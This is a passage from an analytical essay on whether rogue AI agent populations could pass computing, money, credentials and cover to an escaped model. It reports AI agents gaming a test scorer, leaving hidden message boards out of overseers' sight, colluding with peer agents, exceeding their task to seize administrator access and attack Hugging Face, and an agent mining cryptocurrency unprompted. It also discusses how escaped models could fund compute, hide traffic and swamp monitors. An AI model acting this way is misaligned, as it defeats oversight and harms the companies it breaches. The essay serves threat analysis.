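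How long such a machine lasts depends on how soon the account's owner notices the charges. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU per hour, one eight-GPU server costs $576 a day, or a little over $17,000 a month. A small business would notice that on its first bill, but a large company with a big cloud budget might take months. One server is enough to run the version of Qwen3-Coder-480B that stores each parameter in one byte. A more capable later actor would be harder to hide because it would need more servers. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the thief would need 16 servers, at over $9,000 a day, and would probably have to ask the cloud provider for a much larger allowance.

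### What an ordinary infected machine is worth

Ordinary machines are still useful for hiding where an attack comes from, sending spam and storing data. They could also hold a spare copy of an exfiltrated model. A thousand computers with a gigabyte of free disk space each could together store all 960 GB, although none of them could run the model.

The market for paid malware installation provides the best measurements of what such machines are worth and how easily they change hands. A customer supplies a program and pays a "pay-per-install" service to put it on as many computers as the money will buy. The service often relies on affiliates to infect the computers. Some affiliates already run botnets and earn extra by letting the service install other people's malware on the computers they control.

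For *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues wrote programs that imitated the download software of pay-per-install services, and used them to collect whatever customers were paying to install. Between August 2010 and February 2011, they made more than a million downloads from four services, which yielded 9,153 distinct programs. The operators of at least 12 of the world's 20 most widespread malware families at the time were buying installations.

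A thousand infected machines cost between $100 and $180 in the most sought-after countries, such as the United States and Britain, and $7 or $8 in the cheapest. A buyer could get 10,000 machines in the United States for at most $1,800. Caballero and colleagues argue that, at such prices, a botnet owner whose machines have all been cleaned up can simply buy new ones.

In MIT Technology Review's *Most malware tied to pay per install market* (2011), a Berkeley computer scientist put the potential value of botnets at millions of dollars a year. Sellers can make that much at low prices because they sell in volume and can sell the same machine several times. But at those prices, a later actor that inherited 10,000 ordinary machines would have saved less than $2,000.

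Those prices are old. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, a 2016 follow-up, found prices of $0.10 to $1.50 per installation and estimated that the networks drove over 60 million download attempts a week. The prices are not directly comparable, because it covered a more respectable-looking trade, mostly in software that injects advertisements or changes browser settings. Even at $1.50 each, 10,000 machines would cost $15,000, which is not much for a serious criminal group.

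Transfer was fast as well as cheap. When Caballero and colleagues ran one service's download program in a contained laboratory, it brought in spam software, password stealers and other services' download programs in under ten minutes. No seller they observed tried to give a customer exclusive use of a machine. This created a conflict of interest, because each new program made the owner more likely to notice the infection and clean the computer. A rogue population that shared its machines with a newcomer would run the same risk of both losing them.

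### Stolen access to hosted models

The hardware calculation applies only when agents have to run the model themselves. An agent that uses a hosted model needs only a key linked to a paying account. With a stolen key, an agent on a cheap rented server can use a frontier model that needs a rack of GPUs to run.

Sysdig, a cloud security firm, told IT Brew for *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* how the practice had changed since 2024, when the firm says it coined the word "LLMjacking". Thieves at first wanted only free use of AI services, but later began selling the access. By June 2026, Sysdig had seen someone use an unprotected model server on the open internet to power an automated attack tool. The tool appeared to be in testing, and Sysdig did not see it used against anyone else.

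Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on incidents in finance, retail, technology and transport that the Google-owned security firm Mandiant handled in 2026. Thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day for some victims, and some bills reached $1 million before the thieves lost access. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

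That is more than 17 calls a second. If an agent makes one call every ten seconds, the access stolen from a single company could have run about 170 agents at once. The calls cost about $2 each, so they were probably long requests to expensive models. Qu and colleagues give a figure of one dollar an hour per agent for a cheap configuration. At that rate, 300 agents would cost $7,200 a day, and a million dollars would run them for nearly 20 weeks.

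Victims are unlikely to leave a key working for that long if the charges are conspicuous. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* notes that some AI providers detect the abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards. But Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, told IT Brew that attackers who don't automate very heavy use "might fly under the radar". A population at nuisance level might therefore do better using many accounts modestly than using one heavily.

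The trade in stolen access is already well organised. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that some criminals break into companies while others pool the access and resell it. Help Net Security describes one of the resellers, Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes Jet Night can only make a profit by using stolen keys.

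Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the break-ins and cancelled the keys, but the service came back. Other sellers plan for such losses. According to LB.ua, some promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account, and some offer discounts of up to 97%. So the supply can continue even when individual keys don't last long. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, has seen attackers put stolen credentials into a resale service within minutes. It thinks the credentials from two recent attacks on software packages could supply such services for years.

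Other evidence suggests that demand is strong. @IT reports that the average price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* traced one campaign to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions over about five weeks, an average of 972 a day. Nearly everyone who has studied this trade, including Google and Pillar Security, sells security products, which is a reason to discount their warnings somewhat, but the outages and posted prices are harder to dismiss.

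A key's value as a foothold depends heavily on what it gives access to. A key to a hosted model lets its holder use only that provider's model. It would be valuable to a human gang, or to agents that copy only their instructions, but an exfiltrated model cannot use it to run its own weights. For that, it would need a cloud credential that can start GPU machines. Rob T. Lee's "leash" also still applies to a population whose agents all use one company's model, however many stolen keys the population holds.

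Thieves sometimes use a stolen key to gain longer-lasting access. Help Net Security describes intruders who searched companies' databases for more passwords, and others who created extra accounts to keep their access, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. If a company cancelled the original key but missed the extra account, the intruder could still get in.

### How access for bank theft came to deliver ransomware

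The history of cybercrime supports the foothold argument most strongly when it comes to standing access inside organisations, and Emotet is the best example. Security researchers first identified it in 2014 as malware that stole banking logins. Its operators later added the ability to install other programs and began supplying other criminals with access.

According to Arete's *Good Europol Hunting*, the Emotet group began working closely in mid-2018 with the people behind TrickBot, another piece of banking malware, and with the Ryuk ransomware group. Ransomware locks up an organisation's files until it pays. A typical attack began with a malicious email that installed Emotet. After weeks or sometimes months, Emotet installed TrickBot, which stole passwords and explored the network. The criminals could then judge whether the organisation was worth attacking further, and if so, they might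 install Ryuk.

Cybereason's *A One-two Punch of Emotet, TrickBot, & Ryuk Stealing & Ransoming Data* describes Emotet's role in a campaign to steal and ransom data as infrastructure for delivering TrickBot. TrickBot had also outgrown its original purpose. *Ransomware Activity Targeting the Healthcare and Public Health Sector*, a joint alert by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the health department, says its uses included stealing passwords and email, mining cryptocurrency, taking data from shop tills and deploying ransomware. In early 2019 the FBI began to see new TrickBot modules in attacks on high-profile victims such as large corporations.

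In 2018 the US government's computer emergency team said that Emotet infections had cost state and local governments up to $1 million per incident to clean up. Police seized Emotet's servers in January 2021, though it was spreading again within the year. At the time of the seizure, the US Justice Department said Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. An FBI agent told a security conference in 2020 that victims had paid Ryuk's operators about $61 million in ransom by October 2019. These figures overlap and measure different things. The ransom total excludes the losses of hospitals and offices that could not work, and it includes attacks in which Emotet played no part.

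For premise 2, the order of events matters more than the totals. In 2015, an Emotet infection in a hospital's accounts department might have led to a few stolen passwords. By late 2018, similar access could lead to ransomware across the whole network. The main change was in who could use the access. A defender who judged Emotet only by its thefts from bank accounts would have underestimated it, which is the mistake described in the foothold argument.

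However, most Emotet infections never led to ransomware. TrickBot's exploration mattered because it identified the minority of victims worth the effort. A later actor that inherited access to a thousand organisations might find only a few useful, and would need time to work out which.

### When nobody means to sell

Emotet's operators supplied access on purpose. They had customers, prices and a reputation to protect, and they could change their software to suit a buyer. A rogue population may not be trying to supply access at all. Agents still running a rental scam for a long-gone owner have no obvious reason to offer anyone their accounts, and they might not realise that a password they stole for the scam also opens a hospital's network.

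Rogue agents with no other motive to pass on access might sell it because they need money. An agent that has to cover its costs may find that a working cloud credential sells for more than it can make from a week of fake rental listings. It could then end up supplying ransomware gangs without planning to, much as the botnet owners in the installation market let in whatever malware the service sent. The agents would have to find a market, negotiate and collect payment. There is no confirmed case of a rogue population doing this, and agents that run entirely on stolen computing have less need for the money.

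Selling also makes a population easier to find, because police can pose as participants, as researchers have done. Caballero and colleagues needed one to five days of work to write each program that got them inside the installation services. When one service noticed and banned one of their computers, they switched to a different network address and carried on.

If the agents don't sell access to their machines, a later actor could still find or seize them, as state hackers have done with old botnets. The agents' intentions would then matter less, but the later actor would have to do more of the work.

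How much would be there to seize? A population that has lasted for a year does not necessarily hold a year's worth of loot, because credentials expire and owners clean their machines. If the agents obtain new assets at a steady rate, the number that still work settles at

$$\text{working stock} = \text{new assets per week} \times \text{average lifetime in weeks}.$$

Suppose the agents steal 20 credentials a week and each works for two weeks on average. They will have about 40 working credentials after a few months, and still about 40 after three years. If they instead gain lasting access to 20 organisations a week, and each foothold lasts for six months, they will eventually have access to about 520 at a time. Emotet had this longer-lasting kind of access, and its operators kept adding to it. The three hundred fraudsters lose accounts every week and mostly lack such access. Leaving them alone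 for another year would give them few extra accounts, unless they started using the accounts to get inside organisations and stay there.

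## Money and cover

Besides their accounts, the three hundred agents hold some cryptocurrency and a set of false identities with a year of ordinary-looking history. The cryptocurrency is useful to an escaped model only if there is enough of it and someone can use it to get computers. The value of the cover the agents provide is harder to estimate, because it depends on what defenders notice.

### What agents can earn

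The best measurements of what agents can earn come from lawful work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and web apps. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept each result. At launch, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The older figure, which people still cite as evidence that agents can't support themselves, is out of date.

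A 15.8% success rate doesn't necessarily earn enough to cover an AI's costs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the human freelancers' projects cost $632.60 on average. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project and the other two new models up to $50. If a client paid the average price for acceptable work and nothing for anything else, a 15.8% success rate would bring in an average of about $100 per project attempted.

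| Model | Success rate | Spending limit per project | Expected income per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $40 |

If they spent up to their limits, Fable 5 would lose about $50 per project, while Opus 4.8 would roughly break even despite succeeding half as often. Actual costs are lower, because the testers set the limits high enough that most projects finished below them. But a few expensive projects raise the average price, which makes the agents look more profitable than they would be on a typical project. At the median price of $200, all three models would need to spend far less than their limits to make a profit.

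An agent could try to pick better jobs. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that took humans longer, so an agent might go after bigger commissions. At $950 a project, Fable 5 would break even on its full allowance. It would do better still if it could predict which jobs it would get right, but agents seem to be bad at this. The testers found agents too optimistic about their own work. An automated judge, itself an AI agent, passed GPT-5.5's projects nearly three times as often as the human judges did.

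The index also leaves out any project that needs direct contact with the client, so it doesn't measure whether an agent can win a job, negotiate a price or deal with a complaint.

The market for simple freelance work is shrinking too. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of freelance platforms, reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Upwork told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less because customers were doing the work themselves with chatbots. Contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the first quarter, but the average income from each fell by 13%. A rogue agent would have to compete with legal agents that can use the same models and don't have to hide. If an AI can do a job cheaply, the price will probably fall towards the cost of running the AI, leaving a rogue agent little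 to save.

Agents do better at business in simulation. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by giving them businesses to run, has each model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the starting balance as $500 and puts GPT-6 Sol second, with $14,428. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. All three of the newly tested models deceived their suppliers, which would eventually lead a real supplier to stop delivering. Opus 5.5, for example, made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

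Real businesses have done worse. In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco, with $100,000 and three human employees. After five months the shop had taken about $20,000 in sales, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The AI alone had cost about the same, so even without rent and wages, nothing would have been left to pay for stock. Reports conflict on the size of the loss. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months, while etailment reported that just over $60,000 was still in the account after five. One of them probably confused the loss with the remaining balance.

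Running a shop with a lease of $7,500 a month is a hard test, and a rogue agent would be more likely to sell something online. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* covers that case by letting agents invent and run their own real businesses. Eight of the businesses it lists had together made eleven sales and lost $1,142. The largest loss, $503, was from a business selling funeral programmes. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports better results for an agent-run café in Stockholm, but it describes the first two weeks, when curiosity probably brought in many of the customers.

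None of these tests measures how well an agent can make money from crime, as the three hundred agents do. Fraud can bring in money without satisfying customers, and stolen computing removes most of the costs. So the tests are decent evidence that a law-abiding agent would struggle to cover its costs, but weaker evidence that a criminal one would.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

An agent with access to powerful computers could earn money without customers by mining cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a currency's network in return for new coins. An agent called ROME has apparently done this without being asked. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba described the episode in a technical report published at the end of 2025. The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever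 behaviour scores well.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first treated this as an ordinary security problem, perhaps a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals, and when the researchers compared the times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME, the agent being trained, ran code. ROME had opened a connection to a computer outside the system and diverted GPUs from the training to mine cryptocurrency, although its tasks required neither.

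The researchers attributed the behaviour to how they had trained ROME, rather than to any instruction. Their account, a short passage in a long report, shows that an agent can start acquiring resources as a by-product of training on other things. This makes it a little more plausible that agents still working for a long-gone owner would build up a foothold nobody asked for. The account doesn't show that ROME had a plan for the money, or that it could have kept itself running on the proceeds.

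Mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers is a wasteful source of income. Sysdig estimated in 2022 that criminals made about $1 from mining for every $53 they added to their victims' cloud bills. The ratio depends on the hardware and the cryptocurrency, but at that rate an eight-GPU server that rents for $576 a day would earn about $11. The server would be worth much more than that to an escaped model. A rogue population that used its GPUs for mining would earn little money from the asset that the later actor most needs.

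### What a year of savings would buy

Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Their cheap configuration costs about $168 a week to run. If the report is right, the agent would have cleared about $32 at that cost.

If each of the three hundred agents did as well every week for a year and saved the whole surplus, together they would have $499,200. This estimate is generous, because it multiplies one agent's surplus from one week by 15,600 and assumes there are buyers for 31 million more blog posts. A more cautious guess would be a dollar a day from each agent. Fraud could bring in more. If each agent ran on stolen computing and took one $500 deposit a month for a flat that didn't exist, the population would collect $1.8 million in a year.

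The next table shows how long these sums would pay for one eight-GPU server, or for the sixteen servers that a model with 10 trillion parameters might need, again assuming $3 per GPU per hour.

| Savings | One server | Sixteen servers |
|---|---|---|
| $109,500 (a dollar a day per agent) | 190 days | 12 days |
| $499,200 (the blogging surplus) | 2.4 years | 54 days |
| $1.8 million (a monthly deposit per agent) | 8.6 years | 195 days |
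| $1.5 billion (the Bybit theft) | About 7,100 years | About 450 years |

The last row shows the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, in which hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The three hundred agents would have to save their blogging surplus for three thousand years to match it. A later actor able to steal on that scale would not need their savings, but a few hundred thousand dollars might be very useful to a less capable actor in its first weeks.

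The agents might not save any money. In Qu and colleagues' design, an agent copies itself once it has enough money to pay for the copy, so the population spends its surplus on growth. The population in premise 1, whose size stays level, is more likely to save, provided that it isn't spending everything on replacing the accounts it loses.

It also matters how the agents hold their money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements, in which each copy has its own wallet, all the copies share one, or each keeps a private wallet and pays a kind of tax into a common one. They expect the arrangements with a common wallet to come first, because those let the developer take a share. If the developer later disappeared, the agents could go on paying into a wallet that nobody emptied, and whoever obtained its key would get everything in it at once. Separate wallets would be harder for the police to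 find, but also more work for a later actor to collect.

### Turning money into computers

An escaped model with half a million dollars in cryptocurrency still has to find someone who will rent it sixteen servers. It can't open a bank account because it has no legal identity. Andon Labs' founders solved this problem for Luna, the agent with the shop, by signing the lease, putting the money in an account and giving Luna a debit card.

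A rogue AI could use cryptocurrency to avoid some identity checks. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone can open an account and move funds without registering or showing identification, and that nobody can reverse the payment. They list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the possible dangers. Some companies already sell model access or cloud computing for cryptocurrency. But they also note that cryptocurrency is little used for payments, so an agent that can pay in nothing else has fewer sellers to choose from.

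Identity checks probably matter more for larger orders. A customer renting one small server may need only a working payment card. A new customer who wants 128 data-centre GPUs for two months is likely to talk to a salesperson, who will ask which company they represent and what the machines are for. An account with a year of normal use and paid bills might get a larger allowance with fewer questions. The false identities could therefore be more useful to an escaped model than the savings, because it could steal money in a day but would need a year to build that account history.

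Investigators can also trace the money, because most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger. Exchanges can freeze stolen coins that reach them. Nobody can disable a wallet, as Qu and colleagues say, but the companies that issue the main dollar-linked coins can freeze those coins inside it. Against a capable thief, however, investigators may be able to trace far more money than anyone manages to freeze. Two months after the Bybit theft, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money and had lost track of about 28%. Only about 4% was frozen.

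A small population might attract little scrutiny, since few investigators will spend weeks tracing $500 deposits. So tracing and freezing funds is weak protection against a nuisance-level population, which would hold only modest sums.

Human helpers could loosen the identity limit considerably. A helper with a real passport can rent an office, register a company and talk to salespeople, and needn't know that the client is an AI. North Korea has used such helpers for years to get its IT workers hired by foreign companies that wouldn't knowingly employ them. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for her part in one such scheme, which brought in more than $17 million from over 300 companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her home so that workers abroad appeared to be in the United States.

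That is more than the three hundred agents would earn in any row of the table. But the case also shows the drawbacks of using helpers. They take a share, and the police can trace them to an address, arrest them and question them. A helper who realises that the employer is software might also keep all the money, since the software could hardly report the theft.

### Hiding where traffic comes from

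"Cover" can mean three things. The most familiar is hiding where traffic comes from. If an attacker sends commands through an infected home router, the victim's records contain the router's address, and investigators who trace it find the router's owner instead of the attacker.

States use criminal networks for cover. In February 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a network of hundreds of home and small-office routers that Russian military intelligence was using. The department said that criminals, not the Russians, had built the network. They had infected badly secured routers with malware called Moobot to make money. The intelligence officers then added their own tools and used the routers to hide and support a spying campaign that involved password theft against governments, armed forces and companies.

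Moobot is good evidence that a foothold built by petty criminals can give cover to a much more serious actor. But cover is also easy to get elsewhere. In January 2026, Google's threat analysts reported that more than 550 threat groups, including some from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, had used addresses from a single proxy network, IPIDEA, in one week. An escaped model could buy the same service to hide its address.

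The three hundred agents might even give a later actor worse cover than a router that had never been used for fraud. Banks and email companies keep lists of addresses that have sent them fraud, and after a year of fake rental listings, many of the agents' addresses would probably be on those lists.

### One serious incident among a thousand

Another kind of cover comes from the number of minor incidents that defenders have to deal with. Suppose that a security team has a filter that catches 95% of serious incidents but also wrongly flags 2% of minor ones. In one month there is a single serious incident among 1,000 minor ones. The filter flags about 20 of the minor incidents, so the share of alarms that are real is

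$$\frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 1000} = \frac{0.95}{20.95} \approx 4.5\%.$$

With only 50 minor incidents, the same filter raises about one false alarm, and the share is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 50} = \frac{0.95}{1.95} \approx 49\%.$$

The filter flags the serious incident 95% of the time whether there are 50 minor incidents or 1,000. But suppose the team has time to investigate only five alarms and can't tell them apart beforehand. In the quiet month it can check every alarm, so it finds the serious incident 95% of the time. In the busy month there are about 21 alarms, and the team's chance of finding the serious incident falls to about 23%. The team may also stop taking the filter seriously after finding that about 95% of its alarms are false.

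Three hundred agents are unlikely to have this effect, because they would add very little to ordinary crime. In the deposit example, they would cheat 3,600 people a year, while the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024. Even if every victim complained, the agents would increase the total by less than half a percent.

The effect would be much larger in a team that looked only for rogue AI. The three hundred agents might generate nearly all of that team's cases, and someone who had closed forty reports of a chatbot renting out flats that don't exist might close the next one without reading it carefully. This would help an escaped model, whose activity could look similar. It would help a human gang with conventional tools less, because a different team would handle its attacks.

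The Alibaba team made a similar mistake at first, but could correct it because it had detailed records of its own agent's activity. A team investigating someone else's agent would not have those records.

### Doubt about who is responsible

The third kind of cover makes people unsure who was behind an incident, even though the incident is visible and the address is known. In February 2018, malware disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The attackers had imitated the code of a North Korean hacking group, and some early analyses pointed to North Korea. US prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack in October 2020, two years and eight months later.

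A well-known rogue population would be an obvious suspect for a later actor's activity, particularly if that actor used the same accounts or the same open-weight model. An escaped model could hide among that population from a developer searching for its stolen weights. A government that had deliberately released agents could claim that they were part of the known population, and the claim might be hard to disprove.

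But doubt about who controls the machines mainly delays punishment, diplomacy and the search for the culprit, and does little to protect the machines themselves. A hosting company can close an account that is attacking a hospital without knowing whether a teenager, an intelligence service or an AI is behind it. If the later actor needs to keep particular servers running, it gains little from this doubt, and much less than a human group that fears prison or sanctions.

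### How a nuisance can help defenders

A rogue population could also make things harder for a later actor. If three hundred agents caused trouble for banks for a year, the banks would learn to recognise rogue agents. Fraud teams would write filters for them, cloud companies would tighten their identity checks, and governments would fund countermeasures. A more capable model that escaped later would then face better-prepared defenders.

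Computer security largely began as a response to a worm that wasn't designed to destroy anything. In November 1988 the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the computers then connected to the internet within a day, slowing them down. Within days the American military's research agency had funded the first permanent team to coordinate responses to such incidents. Defenders were therefore better organised when more destructive worms arrived than they would have been if the Morris worm had never spread.

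This effect could outweigh the foothold. As before, a handover happens with probability $h$ and raises the later actor's chance of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$. Let $d$ be the amount by which the defenders' extra vigilance lowers that chance, whether or not there is a handover. A surviving population then changes the later actor's chance of success by

$$h \times (p_1 - p_0) - d.$$

With the earlier made-up values, $h = 0.3$ and $p_1 - p_0 = 0.05$, the first term is 1.5 percentage points. If vigilance lowered the later actor's chance by two percentage points, the population would make the world slightly safer. Nobody has measured either number, and a small change in either could reverse the sign of the net effect.

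Vigilance could also undo the crowding effect, because engineers would use the minor incidents that cause it to improve the filter. If they cut the share of minor incidents that the filter wrongly flags from 2% to 0.1%, then 1,000 minor incidents would cause one false alarm instead of 20, and about half of the alarms would again be real.

There are good reasons not to count on this, because people often ignore even very loud warnings. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disabled computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, by using a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already fixed. Anybody who followed the news that month had a reason to install the fix. Six weeks later, NotPetya used the same flaw in what the White House later called the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. NotPetya also used stolen passwords to reach machines that had the fix, so complacency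 explains only part of the damage.

Defenders may also learn the wrong lessons. Filters trained to recognise clumsy rental scams might be useless against a model that behaves like a competent systems administrator. The agents most likely to survive for a year are those that attract the least attention, so defenders may learn less from a long-lived population than from one they catch in its first month.

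Defenders can learn from a population without leaving it running. A team that removes it early can keep copies of its files, publish how it worked and use the case to ask for a bigger budget. Some behavior would take longer to appear, such as how the agents adapt when banks change their checks, but researchers could study much of that on an isolated network. The Morris worm affected security funding within days, without anyone having to keep it running.

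## How a later actor could take over what a population holds

The three hundred agents' accounts, savings and false identities help an escaped model only if it can get control of them. Premise 3 is that it can, and there are four ways this could happen.

In *cooperation*, the agents let the newcomer use what they have, or go to work for it. In a *sale*, they trade what they have for money or something else they want. In a *seizure*, the newcomer takes it without their agreement, by breaking into their machines, changing the passwords or rewriting their instructions. In a *discovery of leftovers*, the newcomer finds passwords, files or working access that the agents left behind, perhaps after the last of them has stopped running.

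However the takeover happens, the later actor has to find the foothold, and the assets have to be useful to it. The other requirements depend on the route.

| Route | How the newcomer might find the foothold | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | The agents advertise, or answer a message | Trust on both sides, or agents that help anyone who asks |
| Sale | Through a market or a broker | Money, and some assurance that the seller will deliver |
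| Seizure | By scanning for the agents' machines or watching their traffic | The power to take the assets and keep them |
| Discovery of leftovers | By searching the places where agents leave files | Only that the leftovers still work |

The chance of a handover, $h$, is therefore a product of three chances:

$$h = P(\text{finds it}) \times P(\text{can use it}) \times P(\text{obtains it}).$$

If these are 60%, 70% and 70%, then $h$ is about 0.29, close to the made-up 0.3 used earlier. If the agents hide so well that the newcomer has only a 10% chance of finding them, $h$ falls to about 0.05, even though they are no less willing to help.

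Criminals sell each other stolen access every day, so the sale route works between humans. The closest evidence from AI systems for the other routes comes from incidents between May and July 2026, and most of it involves OpenAI's agents.

### Notes on a software server

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes with little or no internet access. The agents still have to install software, so OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a product that stores software packages, and gave them a shared login. OpenAI says it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another in most of these settings.

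The message board began by accident, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but the attempt left a file on the server. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't access either. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and started writing their own. The shared login already let them write files, so they didn't have to break into anything.

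By 26 May, agents were using information from the board to help them get onto the internet. On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test made themselves administrators of the server, and for the next week they used the board to exchange commands, results and credentials. Their activity crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found.

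That wiped the board, and the researchers who did it didn't know the board existed, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*. OpenAI's responders had seen signs of it on 27 June, when they noticed agents using the server to exchange messages, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new board, this time with messages written into folder names. While the first board was running, OpenAI was training the model that would build the second. The wipe destroyed the old messages, but the model may already have learned in training that leaving messages works. OpenAI's report notes the overlap between the training and the first board but doesn't show that it caused the rebuilding. If it did, the first board's most lasting effect was a habit in the model's weights,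 which wiping a server would not remove.

### What later agents inherited during the attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the second board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

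The agent that started the main board had been given an impossible hacking task and posted a request for help. More than 50 others joined within a few hours. About ten hours in, a new agent arrived with the same task, and the founder gave it a dossier of the research so far and named it a successor. During its active periods, the successor sent about 10% of all the work assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. This newcomer had no history, but it obtained the founder's findings and helpers because the founder chose to share them.

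Most of this work was meant to cheat the program that scored the test. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where agents in later evaluations could use them. By the next day, the board also held a credential for Hugging Face's production systems. An unreleased research model led the attack, but an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

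The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. Within 13 hours of getting into the first worker, they had administrator-level access to several of the company's computing clusters. It's unclear how much of this a lone agent could have done. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached some milestones that a single long-lived agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have, but they also saw a lot of coordination that may only have distracted the agents.

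The agents were quick to trust. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". However, these agents all came from one developer, faced the same kind of test and wanted to cheat the same scorer. An escaped model would have none of those advantages when asking three hundred rental fraudsters for their accounts.

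The clearest case of discovery came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. In a separate evaluation, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the Artifactory store that anybody on the network could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again, without having to negotiate with, pay or overpower the earlier agents, which didn't even have to be running. OpenAI points out that the later agents didn't need to keep software hidden on the server, because they could generate new administrator credentials whenever they wanted.

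Outsiders could also have found what the agents left behind. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, an analysis by the security firm HiddenLayer, draws on more than 500 files that the agents had placed in public repositories. The agents had encrypted some of what they stored in public, but a criminal who found these repositories in July could have collected the rest.

### Information outlived the agents

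None of these agents kept itself running. They ran on OpenAI's computers, at OpenAI's expense, until their runs ended. Many runs stopped at once around the start of 12 July, including those of all the attack's main coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped together. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model, a step that nobody could take against a rogue population.

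The incident involved no self-sustaining population, so it is poor evidence that one can hand over its computers or money. Only information lasted, in the form of notes, credentials, keys and methods. Some of it was still useful to a different model six days after the agents that produced it had moved on or stopped.

It does, however, weaken the connection between premises 1 and 3. A foothold made of information can outlast the agents that built it, so a later actor who finds it doesn't need the population to have persisted. If a defender shuts down three hundred agents but leaves a file of working passwords on a public website, part of the population's foothold remains.

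### DseWiki

During the same months, OpenAI's agents reportedly also used a board on the open internet. The board was on DseWiki, a 25-year-old, largely inactive German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, reconstructed what had happened there. Reuters, which first reported their work, says they discovered the activity in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents.

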